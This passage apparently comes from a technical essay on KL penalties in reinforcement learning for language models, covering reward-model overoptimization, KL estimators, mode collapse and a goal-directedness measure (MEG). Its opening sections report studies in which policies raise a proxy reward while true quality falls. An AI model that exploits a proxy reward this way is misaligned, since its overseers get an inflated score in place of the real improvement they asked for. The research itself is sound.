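with coefficients a and b fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. By these formulas, best-of-n is back at its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 6 nats and then confirmed its predictions up to 10 nats, where n is 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small divergences.

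Larger proxies had a smaller b, which makes the gold score peak higher and at a larger divergence. Training the proxy on more data also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a better gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. Korbak and colleagues cite an earlier finding of the same kind as something that the Bayesian reading does not yet explain, but it follows if the scores of responses from π0 have a normal distribution. With standard deviation σ, the soft-optimal policy raises the mean score by σ²/α and its KL divergence is σ²/(2α²). Eliminating α gives

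gain = σ √( 2 KL )

Real scores are not exactly normal, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in one set of runs. With a penalty, the policy had a higher proxy score at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, since π⋆ has the highest proxy score of any policy with the same KL divergence. But the gold score at a given divergence did not improve. The penalty only kept the policy from moving further, much as stopping training early would have. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

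Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO updates the latest policy at every step, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized.

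Their reasons apply beyond these two methods. Some changes raise the divergence without affecting the reward. If a model learns to open every response with a greeting that the original used 1% of the time, the divergence rises by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Conversely, a targeted change can matter a great deal while adding little divergence. Suppose a model gives a harmful response on one prompt in a thousand, and that response had probability exp(−20), or about two in a billion, under the original. The average divergence over prompts rises by only about 0.02 nats.

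The gold model also limits what we can learn about people from the experiment, because it leaves out errors in the labels, such as when a person prefers a response that only appears good.

### How the data limits the useful budget

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M pairwise comparisons, a share p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may diverge from the reference by at most K nats. They prove that

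gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K is the square-root law derived above. The limit from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N), so the number of relevant responses limits the possible improvement. Aouad and colleagues also give procedures that come within a constant factor of the bound. They recommend raising K in step with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

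Because of the logarithm, the highest possible gain grows slowly with the amount of data. If every response is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 3.77σ to 5.16σ, and raises the useful KL budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two fits are too close to distinguish, but √(log M) fitted better than log M for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

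Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an approximation to π⋆ that reweights samples from the reference, without training any policies. PPO uses KL differently, so a budget in nats that suits these methods may not suit a PPO run. Their bound also levels off when the data runs out, so it doesn't predict the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues observed.

### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

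Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the tokens that the model samples. Let ρ = π0(yₜ)/π(yₜ) be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token, given the text before it. The two most common estimators are

- K1 = −log ρ
- K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Under π, the average of ρ is 1, so both estimators average to the true divergence. Suppose the mouse steps toward the cheese 80% of the time and the reference does so 50% of the time. K1 is then 0.470 after a step toward the cheese and −0.916 after a step away, while K3 is 0.095 and 0.584, respectively. Both average 0.193 nats. K3 is never negative, and many developers prefer it because it usually varies less.

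An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy affects the average by changing both the estimate for each token and how often each token comes up. If a developer adds the estimator to the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the change in the estimates, because it can't pass through random sampling. If the developer subtracts the estimator from the reward, training captures only the change in frequencies. For K1, the changes in the estimates average to zero, so using it in the reward gives the correct gradient, while using it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average.

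We can calculate all the cases for the 80% mouse, whose policy has one parameter, the log-odds of stepping toward the cheese. A positive gradient means that the penalty pushes the mouse back toward the fair reference. The last column gives the results of Shah and colleagues, who trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient for the mouse | Language-model training |
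|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |
| K3 in both | 0.222 (correct) | Better than K3 in the loss alone |

Putting the K3 estimator in the reward pushes the mouse's policy further from the reference, when a penalty should keep it close. GRPO puts K3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of a different penalty, KL(π0‖π) for each token. That penalty also keeps the policy near the reference, which may be why training stays stable.

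Shah and colleagues found that using the K1 estimator in the reward consistently worked better than using the K3 estimator in the loss. At a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the Qwen model's average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. For the Llama model, the advantages were 16% and 4%. They measured both versions' entropy and divergence during training but could not use these measurements to explain the difference in performance.

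Even with the correct penalty, higher coefficients lowered performance, and training without any penalty worked best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where an older copy of the model generates the responses. None of the placements gives a correct gradient there, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized training that was otherwise unstable. Shah and colleagues note that regularly replacing the reference with a recent version of the model can close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

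The choice of estimator matters when measuring a trained model's divergence, although placement doesn't. Suppose a mouse steps toward the cheese 99.9% of the time and away from it otherwise. Its divergence from a 50/50 choice is 0.685 nats. A sample of 100 steps has a 90% chance of containing no steps away from the cheese. In that case, K1 averages 0.692, close to the true value, but K3 averages only 0.193. The rest of K3's expected value comes from the one step in a thousand away from the cheese, where K3 is 493. K3 can therefore make a highly predictable model appear much closer to its reference than it is.

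### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a response is simply right or wrong, we can separate a gain in accuracy from other changes. Let q be the reference's probability of a correct response to a prompt, and p the trained model's. Let π⁺ and π⁻ be the trained model's distributions over correct and wrong responses, and let π0⁺ and π0⁻ be the reference's. Then

KL(π‖π0) = KL(p‖q) + p KL(π⁺‖π0⁺) + (1 − p) KL(π⁻‖π0⁻)

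where KL(p‖q) treats the two success rates as the biases of two coins. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same split for the opposite direction, KL(π0‖π), where the weights are q and 1 − q. A similar split exists for any reward. In the table, "collapse" means that the model replaces all its correct, or all its wrong, responses with a single one that made up 1% of that group in the reference:

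| Change from a reference with 10% success | Success rate | Within correct | Within wrong | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rises to 90% | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Success rises to 90%, correct responses collapse | 1.76 | 4.14 | 0 | 5.90 |
| Success stays at 10%, correct responses collapse | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Success stays at 10%, wrong responses collapse | 0 | 0 | 4.14 | 4.14 |

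A model that has learned to repeat one wrong answer can have more than twice the KL divergence from the original model of one that has raised its success rate from 10% to 90%.

Dymetman shows that KL(p‖q) is the least divergence with which any model can reach success rate p. Even perfect accuracy requires only −log q, which is 2.303 nats for a reference that succeeds 10% of the time. The soft-optimal policy reaches this minimum, and its success rate satisfies

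log( p/(1−p) ) = log( q/(1−q) ) + 1/α

A given α therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every prompt. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires an α of 0.228. With this α, success rises from 1% to 45% on a hard prompt and from 50% to 98.8% on an easier one. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target success rate instead of α, because the target means the same thing for weak and strong models. They can estimate q from a batch of the original model's responses, then calculate α from q and the target.

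### Whether the penalty preserves diversity

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty keeps a model's responses varied. Korbak and colleagues say it maintains the original model's diversity. The soft-optimal policy does this when rewards are right-or-wrong, because it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which keeps their proportions the same. As α falls toward zero, the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model restricted to correct responses. Without a penalty, a model that always repeats a single correct response would score as well as the filtered model.

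Dymetman cites several studies in which training on right-or-wrong rewards made models more accurate on a single attempt but left some of them less likely than the original model to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Since some training methods omit the KL penalty, these results alone don't show whether the penalty causes the loss of diversity or is too weak to prevent it.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues challenge the penalty directly in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. A common intuition is that the direction of the divergence decides how varied the result is, with KL(π‖π0) favouring a single peak and KL(π0‖π) covering them all. As Shah and colleagues summarize the paper, it finds that diversity depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference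 probabilities. The formula for π⋆ shows why. For two responses y and y′,

π⋆(y)/π⋆(y′) = ( π0(y)/π0(y′) ) exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/α )

Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. At α = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the better response 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at α = 0.01, about 22,000 times as likely. If two responses have equal rewards but one is a thousand times rarer in the reference, it stays a thousand times rarer at the optimum. In the last two cases the optimum has little variety, so better training would not add any.

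This argument is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' argument. The penalty preserves the proportions among responses with equal rewards, but not among responses whose rewards differ by much more than α.

A weak penalty also does little to discourage collapse. In the example above, replacing all correct responses with one adds 4.14 nats to the KL divergence. At α = 0.228, this adds a penalty of 0.94 units of reward, more than the 0.8 gained by raising success from 10% to 90%. At α = 0.005, which Shah and colleagues used in their asynchronous runs, the added penalty is only 0.02, so collapsing would raise a model's score if it made the model three percentage points more accurate.

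Dymetman argues that this temptation is common, because a neural network can easily learn to repeat one correct response but may be unable to represent the filtered model. His example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which happens 35% of the time in the original model. The trained model has to choose the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. Gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 combined at α = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at α = 0.1.

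This experiment supports only part of his explanation. Concentrating on three sequences follows from the model's limits, since no model of this type can always be correct and produce more than three. The model π that minimizes KL(p‖π), where p is the filtered model, kept more variety but was correct only 39% of the time. However, the further collapse onto 000 doesn't follow from these limits. A model that divides its responses among 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions is just as accurate as one that always gives 000, and has a smaller KL divergence. It therefore scores higher at any positive α. Models of this type can approximate it as closely as we like, so gradient ascent must have become stuck. Dymetman saw the same problem when he removed the restriction on the model. Starting from a solution for a higher α reduced the problem.

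Dymetman recommends training toward the filtered model with other divergences. KL(π‖π0) only mildly penalizes a model for abandoning responses. If a model drops responses that make up half of the original's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, KL(π‖π0) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while KL(π0‖π) is infinite. He cites two sets of experiments, one of them partly his own, in which divergences closer to this opposite direction preserved more variety.

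The *Plasticity-Preserving* paper proposes a narrower penalty, CoKL, which is KL(π0⁺‖π⁺). It compares only the mix of correct responses, so it doesn't resist a rise in accuracy or hold the model to its old mistakes. Its experiments trained models on mathematics and then on general chat, and measured how much mathematical ability survived. On the scale below, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty:

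| Penalty during chat training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π0) | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| KL(π0‖π) | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

At the largest size, the model with the usual penalty forgot far more mathematics than the one with no penalty. Reversing the penalty's direction accounted for most of the improvement at the two larger sizes. Restricting the comparison to correct responses added little to retention, though it helped the models learn chat. The reversed penalties also use responses sampled from the original model, so training still includes solutions that the new model no longer produces. KL(π‖π0) uses the new model's own responses, so once the model stops giving a solution, the penalty has no examples of it.

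## Splitting a trained policy's information cost

When answers are either right or wrong, a model's KL divergence from its reference is the sum of a part that its success rate requires and a part that comes from other changes. We can split a policy's information cost the same way for any reward, over many steps, if the reference policy is fixed. The required part is the lowest information cost of any policy with the same return, and the rest is excess. With a uniform reference, the required part equals maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues define in terms of prediction.

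### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. To measure how much it helps, they need to know what a system with a given utility function would do. They allow for systems that are less than fully competent by taking the highest-entropy policy for each expected utility that some policy can reach. In an MDP, these are the soft-optimal policies for a uniform reference. Let π_β be the one with β = 1/α, where β can be zero, which gives random action, or negative or infinite.

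MEG is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, relative to a guess at random:

MEG(π) = max E_π[ Σₜ log( π_β(aₜ|sₜ) / u(aₜ) ) ], where the maximum is over β and u is uniform

The soft-optimal policy at β = ln 2 exactly matches the 80% mouse's behaviour, so MEG equals the divergence of that behaviour from a fair choice, 0.193 nats. For a mouse that always steps toward the cheese, the best β is infinite and MEG is 0.693 nats.

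Taking the maximum over β makes MEG independent of the scale of the utility function. If we fixed β at 1 instead, the same always-correct mouse would have an average log-probability of −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2. MEG also stays the same if we add a constant to the utility or multiply it by a negative number, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

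MEG is never negative, and it is zero for a policy that acts at random. It can't exceed the sum of log k over all decisions, where k is the number of actions available at each. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. A mouse can therefore score up to 6.93 nats on a task with ten two-way decisions but at most 0.693 on a task with one, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

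The algorithm for a known utility function searches for the best β:

1. Start with any β.
2. Apply the soft Bellman equations backward from the last step to find π_β.
3. Compare the return of π_β with the return of the examined policy. Raise β if the examined policy's return is higher, and lower β if it is lower.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the returns match, then average the log-ratio in the formula over the examined policy's behaviour.

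Step 3 works because the derivative of predictive accuracy with respect to β equals the difference between the two returns. The accuracy is concave in β, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak. For an optimal policy, β grows without limit, but the MEG estimate still converges.

When we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest MEG over a class of candidates, such as all utility functions of some target variable. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and indifference. For larger classes, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters along with β. This search may miss the best candidate, so its result is a lower bound on the maximum.

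MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a policy's MEG for a distant target is never higher than its MEG for the variables through which its decisions affect that target. If a mouse's steps affect next week's food supply only through the mouse's position tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow's position is at least as high as its MEG for next week's food. So we don't have to trace a policy's consequences indefinitely to find evidence that it is goal-directed.

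### Deriving the split

MacDermott and colleagues do not relate MEG to a KL penalty, but we can derive the relation from the soft Bellman equations. Take any fixed reference π0 and an episode with a finite number of steps. The soft-optimal policy satisfies

log( π_β(a|s)/π0(a|s) ) = β( r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s) )

where V is the soft value at that β. Now add this up over the episodes that the examined policy π produces. The value of each state after the first appears twice, once with a plus sign as the next state and once with a minus sign as the current state. These terms cancel, and V is zero once the episode has ended, so only the value of the starting state is left:

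E_π[ Σₜ log( π_β/π0 ) ] = β( J(π) − V̄ )

Here V̄ is the soft value of the starting state, averaged over possible starts. It is the same for every policy π, so the expected log-ratio of the soft-optimal policy to the reference depends on π only through π's return.

The information cost of π is the expected sum of log(π/π0), which equals log(π_β/π0) plus log(π/π_β). So

cost of π = β( J(π) − V̄ ) + E_π[ Σₜ KL( π ‖ π_β ) ]

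This holds for every β. If we choose the β at which π_β has the same return as π, the first term equals the information cost of π_β, because the divergence of π_β from itself is zero. The information cost of π is then that of π_β plus the divergence of π from π_β. This divergence is never negative, so no policy with the same return has a lower information cost than π_β. The first term is therefore the information cost required for that return, and the second is the remaining cost of π.

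With a uniform reference, MEG is the maximum of the first term over β. This maximum occurs where the returns match, so the required cost equals MEG. A policy's MEG therefore can't exceed its KL divergence from uniform, whichever utility function we choose. If that divergence is small, MEG is low for every goal, but a large divergence doesn't establish a high MEG for any particular goal.

We can check the split on the three-square chain, where each step has a reward of −1. At α = 1, the soft-optimal mouse takes 2.32 steps on average and its information cost is 0.819 nats. A mouse that moves toward the goal with probability 0.906 on both squares also takes 2.32 steps, but its information cost is 0.886 nats. Its divergence from the soft-optimal mouse is 0.032 nats per visit to square A and 0.026 per visit to square B. It visits them 1.22 and 1.10 times on average, so its remaining cost is 0.067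 nats, which equals the difference between the two information costs. This mouse has a remaining cost because it is equally likely to move toward the goal from A and from B, even though a wrong move at B wastes more steps.

For discounted problems, O'Donoghue's *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (2022) proves that a policy's average divergence from the soft-optimal policy is proportional to how far its return minus penalty falls below the soft-optimal policy's. If the two policies have equal returns, this shortfall comes entirely from the difference in their information costs, which gives the split. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity by following the examined policy's trajectories.

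In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) prove a Pythagorean theorem for KL divergences weighted by how often a policy visits each state, with equality for constraints that apply to each state separately. A fixed return is a single constraint across all states, so the split requires the values to cancel as shown above. In discounted problems, they cancel only if the return and the information cost use the same discount factor.

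### Five mice

The table compares three measurements of the same behaviour. The cheese is on either side with equal probability, except in the last row, where it is always on the right:

| Mouse | Return | Cost against uniform | I(S;A) | Required cost (MEG) | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 80% of the time on both sides | 0.6 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Always correct on the left, 60% on the right | 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.274 | 0.193 | 0.164 |
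| Always goes left | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always wrong | −1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Always goes right, cheese always on the right | 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

The first two mice have the same return, so they have the same required cost. The second mouse's remaining cost of 0.164 nats comes from being more accurate on one side than the other, which doesn't improve its return. Mutual information excludes the part of this excess due to the mouse's habit of going left, but still includes the part due to its uneven accuracy.

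The last mouse has no mutual information, even though it goes right, as its goal requires. MEG gives it the maximum score, but would give the same score to a mouse that can only turn right, because MEG depends only on the situations that occur in the episodes.

The remaining cost depends on the utility function we choose. For the mouse that follows a red or blue lamp, all 0.693 nats are remaining cost if we take its goal to be the cheese, but all of them are required if its goal is to match the lamp. A large remaining cost can therefore come from another goal, a habit or an arbitrary choice between equally good actions.

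With a pretrained reference, the required cost no longer equals MEG. If the reference steps toward the cheese 80% of the time, a mouse that steps at random has the same required cost as one that always finds the cheese, 0.223 nats, because making the reference that much worse takes as much divergence as making it perfect. The two mice differ in the sign of β, which is positive for the perfect mouse and negative for the random one. Against such a reference, the required cost measures how much training changed the return, in either direction.

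### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff squares and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each size. In another, they replaced a share of the actions with random ones. They measured MEG both for the actual reward and for a utility function over states that a neural network learned:

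| Policy | MEG for the actual reward (nats) | MEG for a learned utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

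MacDermott and colleagues report that MEG for the actual reward fell as the goal became easier to reach, though it fell only up to three squares and rose slightly at four. They argue that it declined overall because more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well on it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The learned utility scored higher for the larger goals because the optimal agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour better than the actual reward does.

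The split puts the same explanation in nats. If the four optimal policies are deterministic and the episodes have the same length, all four have the same KL divergence from uniform, at least 37.8 nats. When the goal is three squares, only 16.8 of those nats are needed to earn the return. The other 21 or more come from consistently choosing certain routes and squares when others would have done as well.

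For the one-square goal, the learned utility scored 3.5 nats lower than the actual reward. The actual reward is also a function of the state, so a perfect search would have found a utility that scored at least as high. The scores for learned utilities may therefore be several nats too low.

Making 10% of actions random left a MEG of only 2.4 nats for the actual reward, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy with a one-square goal. With four possible moves, this much randomness lowers each step's KL divergence from uniform by only about a quarter, so most of the fall in MEG must come from the penalty for mistakes.

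Suppose an agent makes a single decision among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −10. It chooses uniformly at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks the best action. It therefore picks the best action 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time, for an expected return of 0.6. A soft-optimal agent with the same return picks the three actions 62.3%, 37.5% and 0.2% of the time. It can be much more random because it almost never picks the disastrous action. The first agent's KL divergence from uniform is 0.807 nats, while the soft-optimal agent's is 0.422, the minimum for that return.

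If the utility function rated both wrong actions as equally bad, the same agent's MEG would be the full 0.807 nats. This may be why a learned utility predicted the policy with 10% random actions so much better than the actual reward did. A MEG of 2.4 nats means that the agent's return was so poor that a much more random policy could have matched it by acting carefully near the cliff. It does not mean that the agent had almost stopped heading for the goal.

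### Measuring both parts

For a task small enough for soft value iteration, we can measure the split as follows:

1. Fix the reference, the utility function, the episode length and any discount factor before looking at the policy's behaviour.
2. Sample episodes from the policy as it will actually run, and divide them at random into two sets.
3. Estimate the return from the first set, and find the β at which π_β has that return.
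4. At every state in the second set, use the policy's action probabilities to calculate KL(π‖π0) and KL(π‖π_β) exactly. Sum each over the episode and average over episodes.
5. The first average is the total cost, the second is the remaining cost, and their difference is the required cost.
6. Resample whole episodes many times, repeat steps 3 to 5, and report the range of each part along with its value and the sign of β.

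Step 4 averages the log-ratio over all the actions the policy could take in a state, rather than recording it only for the action taken. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes this method for language models. Averaging this way keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces its variance. For the 80% mouse, the average of the sampled log-ratios over 100 steps has a standard error of 0.055 nats, whereas the exact calculation gives 0.193 nats at every step. In longer tasks, some variation remains because episodes pass through different states.

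Calculating both parts at the same states also limits the error caused by a poor estimate of the return. Suppose the 80% mouse happens to succeed on 82% of the steps in the first set. The required cost of an 82% success rate is 0.222 nats. Subtracting this from the total cost of 0.193 would give a remaining cost of −0.029, which is impossible. The procedure above gives 0.191 for the required cost and 0.001 for the remaining cost, close to the true values of 0.193 and 0.

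We use two sets of episodes because fitting β to the same data we score inflates MEG. MacDermott and colleagues describe an average over sampled trajectories as an unbiased estimate, but this is true only if β is chosen independently of the sample. For example, a mouse that steps at random has a MEG of zero. If we watch it for two steps, there is a 50% chance that both go the same way, toward the cheese or away from it, and the fitted score is then 0.693 nats per step. Otherwise the score is zero, so the average is 0.347. Over 100 steps the bias shrinks to about 0.005. With separate sets the estimate is biased downward instead, because any β other than the best one gives a required cost that is too low.

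Fitting β to sampled returns can fail when a policy is near-optimal. If a mouse steps toward the cheese 99.9% of the time, 100 sampled steps will probably contain no mistakes. The fitted β is then infinite, π_β assigns mistakes zero probability, and the estimated remaining cost is infinite too. We can avoid this by fitting β to the lower end of the confidence interval for the return. If that lower end is a 97% success rate, the estimated required cost is 0.659 nats, below the true value of 0.685.

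For an optimal policy, comparison with a policy that chooses evenly among the optimal actions can replace the fit only when the choice among those actions doesn't affect later information costs. MacDermott and colleagues describe the limit of infinite β as this even policy, which is correct only under the same condition. Suppose a mouse first chooses between two rooms and then chooses left or right. In one room both directions lead to cheese, and in the other only one does. Choosing the rooms evenly has an average information cost of 0.347 nats. Choosing the easier room two thirds of the time lowers it to 0.288, with the same perfect return. Müller and Cayci's results imply that, as α approaches zero, the soft-optimal policy approaches the optimal policy with the least divergence from the reference, which here is the one with a cost of 0.288.

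### Larger models

Soft value iteration is impractical for most deep networks, but we can still bound the required and remaining parts of a policy's information cost. We train a second policy under the KL penalty until it matches the examined policy's return. Any policy with that return has at least the required cost, so the second policy's cost is an upper bound on the required cost. The difference between the two policies' costs is then a lower bound on the remaining cost. If the examined policy's cost is 50 nats and the second's is 20, at least 30 nats were unnecessary for the return. This holds even if the second policy isn't soft-optimal.

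Using an approximate soft-optimal policy in place of π_β is riskier. The two averages still add up correctly for any substitute, but the first may no longer be the required cost. At the extreme, if the substitute were a copy of the examined policy, the remaining cost would appear to be zero whatever the policy did.

A language model that gives a single response is easier to measure, because the whole response counts as one action. For each prompt, averaging exp(βr) over the reference model's responses gives the soft value, and we can use these values to calculate the minimum KL divergence required for any return. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) develops estimators that recover the whole trade-off between KL divergence and reward from the reference model's samples alone. A developer can therefore estimate the minimum for a target reward without training a model to reach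 it. The estimates will be poor if responses with rewards that high are too rare to appear in the samples.

Even a simple selection method can have a remaining cost. Suppose the reference model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we draw two responses and keep the better one. The average score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, at a KL divergence of 0.193 nats. The soft-optimal policy needs 0.173 nats for the same average, so the remaining cost is 0.020 nats. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates a negligible gap between the KL divergence of the soft-optimal policy and that of Best-of-Poisson, a related method that draws a random number of responses.

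### When the reference is the policy's own average

The derivation compares both the examined policy and the soft-optimal policy to the same reference. When the penalty is the mutual information I(S;A), each policy's reference is its own average action distribution, so the split needs a correction.

For a single decision, let π° be the policy with the least mutual information at the given return, and let p° be its average. The examined policy's average is p. If p° gives every action some probability, the same steps as before lead to

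I(S;A) = I°(S;A) + E[ KL( π ‖ π° ) ] − KL( p ‖ p° )

where I° is the mutual information of π°. The last term appears because the examined policy's cost is relative to p, while the cancellation uses p°. For the mouse that is always correct on the left and correct 60% of the time on the right, the formula gives 0.274 = 0.193 + 0.164 − 0.082. The excess over the value-information curve is therefore 0.082 nats, only half of the mouse's divergence from the best policy.

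We could instead freeze the reference at this mouse's average, which is 70% left. The exact split then holds again, with 0.226 nats counted as required and 0.049 remaining. However, 0.226 is higher than the 0.193 nats of mutual information that the return requires. The policy that achieves this return with the lowest KL divergence from the frozen reference goes left only 62% of the time, so the 0.226 nats include a penalty for the difference between its average and the reference.

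In tasks with many steps, π° is also hard to find, because the Blahut-Arimoto procedure can converge to a poor solution. The estimate of the required mutual information could then be too high, which would make the excess look smaller than it is.

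## Checking whether the number tracks a goal

A mouse that can only turn right gets the maximum MEG score if the cheese is always on the right. Its required penalty is correct, but the score is poor evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese. Before we treat a measured penalty as evidence of a goal, we need checks that would reveal other explanations, such as an inability to turn left.

### Goals fitted after the fact

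When we don't know the goal, we can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of ten junctions in a maze to decide which way a mouse will always turn there. A utility function that gives a point for each of those turns predicts the mouse perfectly, so its MEG is 10 ln 2, or 6.93 nats. For the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would be uninformative.

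MacDermott and colleagues mention two remedies: leaving actions out of the utility function, and penalizing complex utility functions. In the maze, we can calculate how large the penalty should be. Ten two-way turns allow 1,024 deterministic policies. If the class has one utility function for each policy, specifying one takes ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats, and a penalty of that size cancels the score exactly. Specifying one of three attitudes to cheese (wanting it, avoiding it or being indifferent) takes only ln 3, or 1.10 nats, so a mouse that finds cheese at all ten junctions keeps a score of 5.83 nats.

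A more direct check is to fit the utility function in one maze and test how well it predicts behavior in another. A utility function about cheese still predicts what a cheese-seeking mouse does in the new maze, while one fitted to coin tosses predicts new tosses no better than chance.

### Missing variables and unvisited states

The opposite error is to measure the wrong variables and find no goal. Suppose a mouse can carry food to any of four corners and always chooses the north-east one. If we record the exact corner, its MEG is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. If we record only whether the food went north or south, the best prediction gives the two northern corners equal probability, and MEG falls to 0.693 nats. If we record only whether the food reached a corner, MEG is zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a lack of evidence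 doesn't show that there is no goal. We can repeat the measurement with finer variables to see whether MEG rises, but the finest variables nearly record the actions themselves, so any rise must also appear in a new maze.

Even with the right variables, two nearly identical policies can have very different MEG scores because they visit different states. Suppose a mouse first chooses between two doors. One leads to a corridor with ten two-way choices, each worth +1 or −1, and the other leads to an empty room with no rewards. Two mice would both make every corridor choice correctly and wander at random in the empty room. They differ only at the doors, where the first always chooses the corridor and the second always chooses the empty room. The first mouse has a return of 10 and a MEG of 11 ln 2, or 7.62 nats. The second has a return of 0, which is also the expected return of a mouse that acts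 at random throughout, so its MEG is zero. If both mice start inside the corridor, each has a MEG of 6.93 nats.

### The highest and lowest returns

A maximum score doesn't show that the task was hard. A mouse that earns a point for each of ten steps to the right gets 6.93 nats, and so does a mouse that solves a maze with ten junctions. Splitting every step into two half-steps, each with its own choice, doubles the maximum. We can check by scoring a policy on a trivial task with the same number of decisions and actions. If it gets the same score as the policy on the original task, that score reflects the size of the problem.

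The sign of β can identify a policy that scores high by reliably doing badly, but not why it does badly. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese may be avoiding it, or its controls may be reversed. We can test this by swapping the effects of its buttons and giving it time to notice. If the mouse is avoiding the cheese, it will change which buttons it presses and keep avoiding it, whereas a mouse with a fixed, miswired rule will keep pressing the same buttons and start reaching the cheese.

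### Lookup tables and planners

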